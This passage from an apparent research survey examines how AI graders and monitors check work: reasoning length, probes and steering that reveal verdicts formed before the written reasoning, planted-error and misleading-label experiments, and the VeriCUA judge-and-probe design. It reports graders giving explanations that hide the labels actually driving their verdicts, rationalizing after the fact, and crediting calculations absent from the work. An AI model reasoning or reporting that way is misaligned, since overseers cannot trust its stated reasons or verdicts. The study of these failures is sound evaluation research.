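| Reasoning | 51.5% / 70.3% | 77.1% / 96.1% | 2.5 times |

Both studies include Qwen3 4B. Reasoning made it less accurate on math when it was given the answer, but much more accurate in RewardBench's Reasoning category when it had to work out which answer was right. The two tests differ in other ways, but Jayarao and colleagues also gave the 4B grader a reference answer with thinking off. Its accuracy in the Reasoning category rose from 77.1% to 85.7%, about half the gain from thinking. A reference answer therefore seems to replace some of the checking, but not all of it.

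The smallest model stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety even with thinking on. It probably lacked the ability to judge those pairs, so its errors there are weak evidence of satisficing.

Thinking required less extra computation in *SLMJury* than one might expect from the token counts, because processing the prompt accounts for much of the computation. With thinking, the 4B grader used 1.8 times the original computation, and its average accuracy rose by 10.5 points. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead took about eight times the original computation and raised accuracy by 4.5 points.

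*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen3 graders on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most with math and code, where a grader often has to check intermediate steps. It helped little with safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes reduced accuracy. In Jayarao and colleagues' Safety category, a detailed list of criteria raised the 4B grader's score to 95.3% with thinking off, compared with 87.7% for thinking without the list. A clearer standard seems to have helped that grader more than extra reasoning did.

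### Where more reasoning stops helping

Increasing a model's reasoning can have much less effect than turning it on. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026), models graded olympiad-style proofs using a reference solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions on 84% of 200 proofs at both its default and high reasoning settings. The high setting used about 10,400 reasoning tokens per proof, up from 2,400, and raised the cost from $7.07 to $28.61. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 72% to 84% as its reasoning effort rose. A grader that failed every proof would have scored 66% to 72%, depending on the sample, so 72% is not much better.

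*PlaylistEval* (2026) found a similar plateau in graders of very long videos. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 51.7% with minimal reasoning (364 output tokens), 59.2% with a low setting (1,035 tokens) and 59.7% with a high one (1,948 tokens). Sharper images added at most 1.3 points and doubled the cost. *PlaylistEval* concludes that the difficulty was finding the relevant evidence, which would explain why thinking longer about the wrong parts of a video helped so little.

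These results fit a threshold better than a steady relationship. A grader with too few tokens to reason with does worse, but past some point extra tokens help very little. The results for Gemini and GPT-OSS-120B also suggest that no single cut-off, like the one used to flag survey respondents who answer too quickly, would work for every grader.

Short verdicts can also be less consistent, although consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), graders generally became less consistent on easy comparisons when told to give a verdict with no explanation. On hard ones, weaker graders often became much less consistent, but a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly.

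### When longer reasoning does harm

Some of the evidence that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy comes from graders. In *SLMJury*, Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on GSM-Plus fell from 96.0% to 85.5% when it was allowed to reason. Laddha and colleagues report that its errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct working and a wrong final answer. The grader followed the student's plausible steps and accepted the wrong answer, although it had been given the correct one. This looks like satisficing, even though the grader took longer to reach its verdict.

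Longer reasoning can also produce false alarms. When told to be strict, Phi-4-mini scored 86.9% in ten tokens but only 75.7% with reasoning, because it began marking correct answers wrong. This is not a general rule, since other graders became less sensitive to such instructions when they reasoned. Zhang and colleagues describe cases where reasoning led graders to consider irrelevant details. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of graders that review agents' work on computers, found that more effort usually helped, but that at higher effort GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol overestimated how much of a task was feasible.

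Other studies tested models answering questions rather than grading. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant mathematics to trivial questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as the researchers raised its reasoning budget.

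DeepSeek R1 seemed to do much worse when its responses were longer. The researchers sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractions in the prompt, accuracy fell from 70% for short responses to 30% for long ones. But the researchers did not control length here, so the model may have written more because it was already confused. When they raised its reasoning budget directly, this pattern did not appear.

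Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 reasoning models factual questions and no way to look anything up. More reasoning rarely made the models more accurate, but it made some more willing to guess. On one set of questions, 95% of GPT-OSS-20B's new wrong answers at higher effort were to questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. In one example, it first suggested that someone had received an honor "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became fairly sure of the date, which was wrong.

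Zhao and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias. As further evidence, they report that wrong answers first appeared 45.7% of the way through the model's reasoning at low effort but only 17.2% of the way through at high effort. The high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer would usually still have appeared after more tokens. The figures suggest that the model spent a larger share of its reasoning on an answer it had already proposed. A grader could do the same after a first impression that a solution is correct, but this experiment didn't test graders.

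### Can a verdict come before the reasoning?

If a model has settled its answer before it starts to write, the length of its reasoning says little about how it reached that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for early answers with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Five small models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible. The researchers recorded each model's activity at the last token before its reasoning began. They averaged this activity over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

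*w* = *μ*<sub>yes</sub> − *μ*<sub>no</sub>

The probe predicts "yes" more strongly the closer the activity on a new question is to the direction of *w*. Its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, was above 0.9 in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task. On logic problems, where written reasoning usually improved accuracy, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88. This makes sense if models work out more of the answer to these problems as they write.

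A probe can predict an answer from activity that the model doesn't use to produce it. Cox and colleagues therefore tried steering, which means adding a multiple of *w* to the model's activity while it writes. This often reversed the answer, and more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did. Some models then wrote a false premise that supported the new answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others gave true premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them.

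The researchers kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, which weakens the steering evidence because they may have directly changed its choice of the last word instead of an earlier decision. In the one reasoning model they tested, probes had some success at reading the answer early, but steering rarely changed it.

None of these models were grading, but *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 graders on pairs of answers in which the better-looking one was worse. The graders' verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, while probes trained on the same graders' activity reached 84.6%. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%, so the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. The probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels.

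These graders' activity therefore contained useful information that was missing from their verdicts. This is similar to unused ability, but the probes had learned from human labels which information to look for, and the graders had no such help. Mukherjee and Sitaram also changed the activity of 41 graders and could typically reverse a verdict from 58% of the way through the network's layers. That figure is a depth within the computation for one token, so it does not show that a grader decides before it writes its reasoning.

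*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) used probes to predict whether a grader would change its choice if the two answers swapped places. The AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across four small graders. The researchers recorded each grader's activity just before the verdict, after it had written brief reasoning, so this experiment cannot show when the verdict formed either. A more direct test would apply Cox and colleagues' probe to a grader before it begins to reason.

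Some evidence suggests that graders justify their verdicts after the fact. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed the labels that graders saw alongside summaries and found that their explanations often rationalized their verdicts. The study covered only one kind of task and gave no confidence intervals, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere.

### The first token is often not the verdict

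Developers sometimes save money by reading a grader's verdict from its first token. They compare the probabilities of the permitted answers, such as "X" and "Y", and choose the more probable answer without letting the grader write anything. This doesn't always work well, because graders sometimes haven't settled on a verdict by then.

*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested five small graders on pairs of answers. The prompt asked for exactly one character, but three Qwen3 graders would have begun with something else on 12% to 49% of the pairs in JudgeBench, a set of mostly technical questions. The paper compared the verdict forced at the first token with the one the grader gave after writing up to 500 tokens, or up to 1,500 if it had not reached a verdict by then.

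On 924 pairs, the grader did not open its response with a verdict. When it was forced to choose before responding, swapping the order of the answers changed its choice 89.7% of the time, and in almost all of those cases it had picked whichever answer came first. After it had written its response, swapping the order changed its choice 47.5% of the time. Random choices would change 50% of the time, so these graders do not seem to have had a stable opinion even after reasoning.

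This finding limits how far Cox and colleagues' results might apply to graders. A model may well have an answer to an easy question before it writes, but it may not have one yet for a hard question. Villuri and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Qwen3 8B always began with a verdict on short comparisons about following instructions, but did so for only 51% of pairs on JudgeBench. That figure rose to 68% when the permitted answers were "1" and "2" instead of "X" and "Y".

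On pairs where graders gave a verdict first, their reasoning then led them to the other verdict 0% to 5.5% of the time, depending on the grader. So written reasoning can change a verdict, though it seldom did in these small models.

If a verdict has a very low probability after the grader has finished reasoning, that doesn't show that the grader never considered it. Xu tried to find out whether graders had considered the "conflicting" verdict by measuring its probability when they chose a verdict. But the graders had already stated their conclusion in their reasoning, so the verdict token only copied it.

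### Two graders with 120 tokens each

Suppose two graders mark the divisibility problem without an answer key, and each writes 120 tokens before its verdict. The first spends about 12 tokens on each of the ten steps. At step 4 it divides 1,000 by 6 and gets a little over 166. At step 7 it tries 30 and finds the error. The second grader describes the method, calls it standard, praises the clear layout and repeats that the answer is 750.

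| | First grader | Second grader |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens before the verdict | 120 | 120 |
| Steps it tested | 10 | 0 |
| Faults it found | 1 | 0 |
| Verdict | Incorrect | Correct |

A third AI grader could write 20 tokens, test only step 7 and also reach the right verdict. A detector based on length would rank it as the least careful of the three, although the second grader did no checking at all. A sudden drop in length can still be a useful sign when the same grader is marking similar work, but the grader may just have become less wordy.

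### What to count instead

A better measure is the share of claims in the work that the grader tested. In the example, this is 100% for the first grader, 0% for the second and 10% for the third. The clinical-note study *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* used a method that allows this kind of counting, listing the facts in a consultation and then checking whether each one appeared in the doctor's notes. Every flag specified the missing fact, so a person could confirm it. On ten notes where this method and the best ordinary grader disagreed, a physician agreed with the method every time.

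Counting verdicts on separate claims is not enough, though, because a grader can write a label without checking the claim. One grader in the same study labeled 36 facts in about 190 tokens, roughly five per fact, and never used the middle label. It may have compared every fact with the notes without writing the comparisons down, but the output doesn't show this. For a calculation, a stricter count would include only claims where the grader produced something that was not already in the work, such as the number 30 at step 7.

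The amount of evidence a grader cites is another possible measure of checking, but it matters where that evidence comes from. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) asked three graders to quote the wrong passages in answers based on a source document. In answers that contained no errors, they flagged 73% to 80% of the text without the document and 25% to 57% with it, so they quoted more when they had less to check against. In a related test of whether claims had support, their average accuracy across supported and unsupported claims was 57% to 59% without the document and 78% to 80% with it. A useful count would therefore include only passages from the source that confirm or contradict the claim, and a program could verify that each passage appears there.

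Researchers can also test whether the written reasoning affected the verdict. Cox and colleagues replaced their models' reasoning with an ellipsis, and in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of the answers changed. The same test on a grader would show how often its verdict depends on what it wrote. It would be most informative on work with errors that are hard to find, because even a careful grader could get easy cases right without written reasoning.

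## Experiments with planted errors and misleading cues

To find out whether a grader examined a particular fault, researchers plant an error in the work and record whether the grader names it. They keep the work fixed and change one thing about the grader's instructions or information. The experiment is needed because a grader can reason at length, and that reasoning can influence its verdict, even if it never examined the fault.

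### How to plant a useful error

Graders can object to faulty work for the wrong reason, so it matters whether they name the right fault. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Unnati Shah, Samruddhi Kakade and Aum Patel tested graders that check whether a document cited in an answer is still in force. In a pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation, not the documents themselves. It objected to all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason for only 11.

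The test also needs correct answers, because a high catch rate alone doesn't show that a grader is checking. Another model in the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 42 of 48 citations of replaced documents, but it also objected to 43 of 48 answers that correctly cited the same documents for a date before their replacement. It was therefore rejecting nearly every old document without comparing dates.

The planted error must also be a real error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact from a clinical note. A panel of models accepted 71 and rejected the other 55, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Without this check, some graders would have been marked wrong for correctly passing a note that still contained the fact.

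In the finished test, eight versions of a grader were also better at catching added or altered content than missing facts. They scored notes with added or altered content below the correct note 79% to 94% of the time, but did so for notes with a missing fact only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

### A record with missing entries

Shah and colleagues used RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. The publisher's index lists which RFCs have replaced which, so the researchers knew the right verdicts without labeling anything. They chose 48 replacements and wrote questions asking which document specified a given subject on a given date.

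For example, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821 as the standard for sending email in 2008. An answer that cites RFC 2821 for a date in 2020 is therefore wrong. Each faulty answer had three sound ones for comparison:

- an answer citing the new document for the same date
- an answer citing the old document for a date before its replacement
- a "decoy" citing a different old document, which a newer one had updated but not replaced

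The grader received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. No sentence in the abstracts announced the replacement, so the grader had to infer it from how the newer document covered the same subject. In most conditions it also received one line from an amendment record giving the cited document's status.

When the record was correct, each of the four graders caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. This is weak evidence of how well they checked, because a simple program that looked up the record would have caught all 48.

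The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The graders still had both texts. Each cell in the table shows how many of these 24 faults the grader caught, followed by how many of the 48 decoys it wrongly flagged as replaced.

| Grader | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning of gaps |
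|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 18 / 4 | 22 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 / 8 | 9 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 24 / 10 | 23 / 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 / 9 | 9 / 4 | 11 / 5 | 17 / 9 | 17 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 1 |

All four graders caught fewer faults when they had the record. In 75 of the 77 misses with the "in force" wording, they raised no objection. The researchers repeated the test with a second random choice of missing entries, which shared 12 faults with the first. Across the 36 different faults, the catch rate fell by 81 percentage points for Gemini, 61 for GPT-5.5 and Gemma, and 31 for Claude. When a grader missed a fault without the record, it also missed that fault with the record.

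Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded" made little difference. That wording is true, so the record could mislead the graders without containing a false statement. Describing the line as an unverified note from an automated tagger helped much more, as did a warning that the record might omit replacements. Gemini and GPT-5.5 recovered most or all of their lost catches. Claude recovered seven of its eight, but with so few to recover, the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Gemma recovered at most five of 13.

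### What the graders could have caught

Gemini's results are strong evidence of unused ability. It missed 23 of the 24 faults with the ordinary record but only two with the warning. The warning contained no information about any particular document, and both texts were in the prompt each time, so neither missing evidence nor inability can explain most of those misses. The evidence is weaker for Gemma, which missed 11 of the 24 faults even without the record and probably couldn't recognize some of them.

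With the warning, Gemini's catch rate rose from 4% to 92%, while its false alarm rate on decoys rose from 0% to 12.5%. Catches rose far more than false alarms, so Gemini wasn't just objecting more often to everything. But both new rates are almost the same as its results without any record, so the warning seems to have made Gemini set the record aside rather than check more carefully than it did without one.

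Shah and colleagues argue that a grader weighing the record against the texts would have had no reason to flag more decoys after the warning, because the record was right about them. This seems too strong. A grader that learns the record has gaps can't tell which entries are missing, so it should trust every "in force" listing less, including those for the decoys.

Trusting the record was also reasonable. The prompt presented it as a lookup result with no hint that it was incomplete, and following it prevented many false alarms. Stopping at the record is a good rule when records are nearly complete, but not when half the entries are missing. Another possible explanation is that a short, explicit line just before the task outweighed two long abstracts, but this fits less well because the line was just as short and prominent when it came with a warning.

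The main experiment doesn't show whether the graders overlooked the conflict between the record and the texts, or noticed it and sided with the record. To explore this, the researchers added "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list of permitted objections. Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults, and the other graders each chose it for zero to three. Gemini may therefore have noticed many of the conflicts it had passed without comment, in which case it checked far enough but erred in forming or reporting its judgment. But the new option could also have prompted it to look for conflicts it would otherwise have missed.

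It is also unclear how carefully the graders read the texts when they had no record. Gemma caught 29 of 33 replacements where the two documents had nearly identical titles, but only 2 of 15 where the titles differed. Every decoy that a grader wrongly flagged from the texts alone also had nearly identical titles. Some of the lost catches may have come from a quick impression that two documents looked alike.

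The size of the effect for any one grader is uncertain. In the pilot, which used partly different faults, Claude still caught 10 of the 11 faults it had caught from the texts, but in the main test it still caught only 9 of 17. The study also covered only one collection of technical documents, and the researchers tested only one wording for each way of presenting the record. The direction of the effect is much better established than the ranking of the graders.

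### Labels for authors, dates and earlier scores

A score from an earlier evaluation can also mislead a grader. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight graders saw randomly chosen low scores presented as genuine earlier results. Seven gave clearly lower scores as a result. In a related test with GPT-4.1, misleading earlier results reduced accuracy by 7.8 percentage points. With a warning, the estimated loss was zero, although the uncertainty range was from a five-point loss to a gain of nearly five points.

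Labels that have even less to do with the work can change verdicts. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between paired responses, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After the responses, the prompt gave each one a supposed author or date (1950 or 2025). The researchers then swapped only the labels.

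When GPT-4o compared factual answers, it chose the first response 72% of the time if that response was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% of the time if the labels were swapped, a shift of 30 percentage points. Each row of the table gives the shift toward the label listed first.

| Labels | GPT-4o, factual answers | Gemini, factual answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
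| 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human or AI | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Human or unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| AI or unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

A shift of 30 points means at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. More may have changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. The smallest shifts in the table are only three to five verdicts, so they are weak evidence of a general preference.

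The graders also had to give a brief reason for each choice. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six older models and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. These models also seldom mentioned the labels. On factual answers, however, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 235B in 57%, and their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On stories, the same two models almost never mentioned the dates, but their verdicts shifted by 31 and 29 points. The largest shift was 71 points, for Claude 3 Haiku on stories, and its reasons never mentioned the dates.

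These reasons can't show how the graders reached their verdicts. *The Silent Judge* had them give the verdict first and then only a brief explanation, so the reason came too late to affect the choice. Anyone looking for this kind of bias has to swap the labels, because they would usually miss it by reading the explanations.

Following a label resembles strong satisficing, where a respondent uses a hint in the question to choose an answer. But a grader could also read both responses carefully and use the label to settle a close call. The date might be useful evidence for a factual question, since an answer from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, but this reason is much less convincing for stories.

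Neither study planted errors, so there was no known right choice. The shifts therefore don't show that the labels made the graders less accurate. A stronger test would put a serious mistake in the response with the favored label. If the grader normally catches the mistake but misses it under that label, the grader probably checked less because of the label.

### When the right answer hides bad reasoning

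A correct final answer can mislead a grader in much the same way. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged the reasoning in sound solutions to mathematics problems without changing the answers. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or replaced the reasoning with a circular argument. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with instructions and examples that reserved a 3 for flawless reasoning.

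One problem asked how many trucks a boy has if he owns 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cited an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and stated that the answer had to be 20. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and, in its explanation, credited the student with a calculation that wasn't there.

All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also correctly graded at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and at least 97.4% of those with bad reasoning and a wrong answer. But when the reasoning was bad and the answer was right, grading accuracy ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5. The models used more tokens to grade these solutions than to solve the problems, so their errors didn't come from writing too little. Their written reasoning suggests that they often worked out the answer themselves and then accepted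 the solution because its answer matched.

Sun and colleagues directly tested how a solution's final answer affects the verdict in four open models. They selected solutions that a model had accepted, with flawed reasoning but the right answer. They then replaced the model's internal activity for that answer with its activity for a number one higher, leaving the reasoning in the solution unchanged. This changed 52% to 86% of the verdicts, depending on the model.

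This shows that the answer affected the verdict, but it tests unused ability less well than the incomplete record does. A wrong answer is another reason to reject a solution, so a model that changed its verdict may still not have recognized the original flaw. The researchers also used simple classifiers to look for signs of the flaw in the models' internal activity just before the models began to write. For solutions that had fooled a model, the classifiers did little better than chance. The models may have lacked information about the flaw at that point, although they could still have found it by checking further.

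People had less trouble with this task. A group of 195 people solved 80.8% of a set of easier problems and correctly graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers. But they were close to chance when the flaw was a missing step. Convention partly determines how large a gap a solution may leave, so those cases are weaker evidence of poor checking than the circular arguments.

### Is checking harder than solving?

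Some graders may miss errors because checking is hard for them. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, reports that models are often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks, which included multiple-choice questions, programming and problems with several steps. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they missed small errors in solutions that were nearly right. Inability to check and stopping too early would both produce this pattern of false passes.

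The study of clinical notes supports this explanation. Changing the instructions, combining several verdicts and automatically improving the prompt all affected how readily graders flagged a note, but none made them usefully better at detecting missing facts. A different procedure, such as the two-stage check described earlier, may help more than extra effort.

However, a gap between solving and checking can also indicate unused ability. Suppose a model solves 95% of a set of problems. It could grade a final answer by solving the problem without looking at the proposed solution and then comparing the two answers. Its verdict will be right whenever its own answer is, so it would grade at least 95% of answers correctly. If it scores only 80% as a grader, it has failed to use a method it can carry out. It may not have had enough tokens, or the proposed solution may have misled it.

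This method can't detect bad reasoning behind a right answer, as Sun and colleagues' experiment shows, and it doesn't apply to work with no single correct answer. It also fails when the grader and the solver make the same mistake. A grader that treats the common multiples of 6 and 10 as the multiples of 60 would get 750 on the divisibility problem and confirm the wrong answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models are biased toward accepting solutions that resemble their own, and recommends choosing a verifier that reasons differently from the solver.

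Graders miss some errors that they are able to detect. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that explicit criteria made verification more accurate, and in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a prompt to verify claims raised error detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. But most errors in the second study still went undetected, so skipping obvious checks can explain only some of the misses.

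### Do graders stop after the first error?

A grader that only has to pass or fail a solution can reasonably stop at the first error. Stopping there is a problem when the grader has to list every error, as a peer reviewer does, or when the first error is trivial and a later one is serious.

Radiologists call a similar problem "satisfaction of search". After they find one abnormality in a scan, they become more likely to miss another. Researchers in the 1960s thought that radiologists stopped searching because the first find satisfied them. Nobody tested this explanation for about 30 years, according to the review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (2021). The first test found that radiologists spent as long on scans with two abnormalities as on scans with one.

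Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, found better evidence of early stopping. They asked 60 people without radiology training to find faint faces hidden in pictures of forests. Each picture had a version with an easy face, one with a hard face and one with both. Participants found the hard face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% when the easy face was there too. Searches that missed the hard face lasted 16.5 seconds when it was the only face and 12.8 seconds when the participant had found the easy one. People who searched longer after finding an easy face found more of the hard ones.

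A smaller test with 18 radiologists found a drop from 68.5% to 50.0%. The radiologists also ended their search earlier after finding an easy face.

Stopping earlier may have been sensible in this experiment. A hard face appeared in a third of the pictures with an easy face and in half of those without one. Participants didn't know these proportions, but they could have learned them during the task. They were also short of time, so it made sense to spend less of it on pictures where they had already found a face.

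People can miss things for reasons other than stopping early. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites a study in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules missed a picture of a gorilla in the scan. Eye tracking showed most of them had looked straight at it. The paper suggests that AI models have a similar problem when they stop after finding what the prompt asked for.

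Researchers could test AI graders for this with the design of the forest experiment, planting the same error alone and beside another one. A large benchmark of AI peer reviewers comes fairly close. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Each altered copy contained four errors, one each in the mathematics, numbers, citations and general text. Each error could be subtle, clear or blatant. The best system on the astrophysics papers found 70.6% of the errors, and the best on the machine learning papers found 81.1%.

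The researchers then asked whether a blatant error drew attention away from the other errors in the same copy. Detection was 47% when the most serious neighboring error was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. Detection was 4.9 percentage points lower with blatant neighbors than with clear ones, with a 95% interval from an 11.8-point drop to a 1.2-point rise. They found no measurable effect, but their results are also compatible with a ten-point drop, about the size of the effect in the forest experiment.

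The comparison has other weaknesses. Every altered copy contained four errors, so it can't show whether the presence of *any* other error makes a reviewer stop early. Severities were random, so the other three errors in a copy were all subtle in only about 1 case in 27. The severity labels are also a poor guide to which error a reviewer finds first. In the general text, reviewers found subtle errors such as typos more often than clear ones such as a mismatch between methods and results. Finally, the analysis included two systems that found fewer than 3% of the errors, and such systems rarely find even one error after which they could stop.

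In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 review papers containing planted errors. It found 59.8% of the errors when it reviewed the whole paper in one response, and 71.6% when a system called OpenAIReview gave it one passage at a time with a running summary. The difference may partly reflect early stopping, since a model that stops after its first few finds has to start again with each passage. But shorter passages are also easier to check, and the OpenAIReview prompt included a list of things to look for. The benchmark measured only the share of planted errors found, so some of the gain may have come with extra false alarms.

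The divisibility problem could provide a cleaner test. One copy would contain only the error in step 7, a second would also have a wrong count in step 4, and a third would have the extra error in step 9 instead. The grader would have to list every error in each copy. If it works through the steps in order and stops at the first error, it will miss the error in step 7 more often in the second copy than in the first, but not in the third. If a second error merely distracts it, it should miss step 7 more often in both. Detecting a drop from 58% to 48% in how often it catches the step 7 error, with 80% probability, would take nearly 400 independent gradings of each copy.

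## Graders that gather evidence, and monitors that read long records

Graders that gather evidence leave a log of what they examined and when they stopped. In these logs, graders sometimes stop too early and sometimes search for too long. Many wrong verdicts also come from graders that already had the evidence they needed.

### VeriCUA: one model judges and another looks

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies graders for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. Developers want to reward these agents for finishing tasks, but an agent's screenshots may not show whether it finished. If the task was to edit and save a document, the last screenshot may show the right text even though the file on disk is unchanged.

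VeriCUA divides the grading between two models. The Judge reads the task, the agent's list of actions and its latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks, for example that a document has a new title, and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It returns "success" if it has marked every check as satisfied and "failure" if it has marked any as violated, and either verdict ends the evaluation. If some checks are unresolved and none are violated, the Judge sends the unresolved ones to the Probe, a second model that operates the live software from the point where the agent left it. The Probe looks for evidence without repairing the agent's work and reports back, and the Judge decides again. The Judge can use the Probe at most twice, for up to 15 actions each time.

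The researchers trained only the Judge. It first imitated about 1,270 verification records in which a larger model, Kimi K2.6, had reached the right verdict. It then practiced by reinforcement learning on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks where a program can establish the true outcome. The reward depended on the verdict and on whether the Judge had used the Probe:

| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
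|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Still uncertain, or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These rewards imply a stopping rule. Suppose the Judge would be right with probability *q* if it relied on the screenshots, and with probability *r* if it used the Probe first. Its expected reward is 1.7*q* − 0.7 without the Probe and *r* − 0.3 with it, so probing is better when

*r* > 1.7*q* − 0.4

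If probing always led to the right verdict, the Judge should probe whenever its immediate verdict had less than about an 82% chance of being right. If probing led to the right verdict 90% of the time, the threshold would be about 76%. Through its rewards, the Judge learns when screenshots tend to be enough, without calculating these thresholds. This gives it a substitute for the odds that the stopping formula requires, at least on work similar to its training tasks.

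One weakness of this schedule is that it scores an uncertain verdict lower than a wrong one, which rewards a Judge for guessing when it can't settle a case. The verifier in a separate system with the same name, described in *VeriCUA* (2026), keeps checking until it has settled the essential requirements or used up its budget, and it can abstain if the evidence is still insufficient.

### What training changed

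Wang and colleagues compared the graders' verdicts with the true outcomes of 614 attempts at desktop, phone and web tasks. Within each set, every Judge in the table used the same Probe. The untrained Judges had only instructions.

| Judge | Desktop | Phone | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 81.88% | 64.00% | 58.50% | 68.13% |
| Kimi K2.6, untrained | 75.85% | 74.00% | 59.00% | 69.62% |
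| Qwen3-VL 4B, untrained | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% | 69.58% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, trained | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% | 74.08% |
| MiniCPM-V 1B, untrained | 52.29% | 58.75% | 40.50% | 50.51% |
| MiniCPM-V 1B, trained | 77.11% | 75.50% | 62.25% | 71.62% |

Adding two worked examples to the instructions changed the averages of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by at most about one point. The trained 4B Judge used 48% to 60% fewer Probe tokens than GPT-5.4 with the examples, depending on the set of tasks.

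Wang and colleagues conclude that a grader's strategy matters more than its size. The averages support this, but GPT-5.4 was about as accurate as the trained 4B Judge on desktop tasks, and GPT-5.4's low average comes from the phone and web tasks. The 4B Judge was trained only on desktop tasks, and training raised its accuracy on web tasks by 1.25 points, or five verdicts out of 400. The cost savings are better established than the advantage in accuracy.

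Learning when to stop accounts for only part of the improvement. On desktop tasks, imitation raised the 4B Judge's agreement from 73.73% to 79.41%, and reinforcement learning added another 2.59 points. Training improved the Judge's verdicts both without probing and after probing, so the Judge probably also became better at reading screenshots.

The trained Judge also became better at choosing checks. The researchers examined 33 desktop cases where the screenshots lacked the decisive evidence but the Probe could still reach it. When the trained Judge requested the checks, 61.9% of the Probe's actions were aimed at relevant evidence, compared with 47.6% when GPT-5.4 did. In one case, the task was to disable the Presenter Console feature. The trained Judge specified where to find the setting, and the Probe confirmed it in two steps. Another Judge gave only the feature's name, and the Probe took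 nine steps without finding the setting.

### How often the Judge looked

Wang and colleagues also used the 4B Judge, with and without training, to supply rewards for a computer-use agent. During these runs, the untrained Judge tried to use the Probe in 5.70% of cases and the trained one in 4.28%. In the rest, they relied on the screenshots. The trained Judge probed less but agreed with the true outcome more often (81.4% versus 77.8%). The researchers give no comparable probing rate for GPT-5.4.

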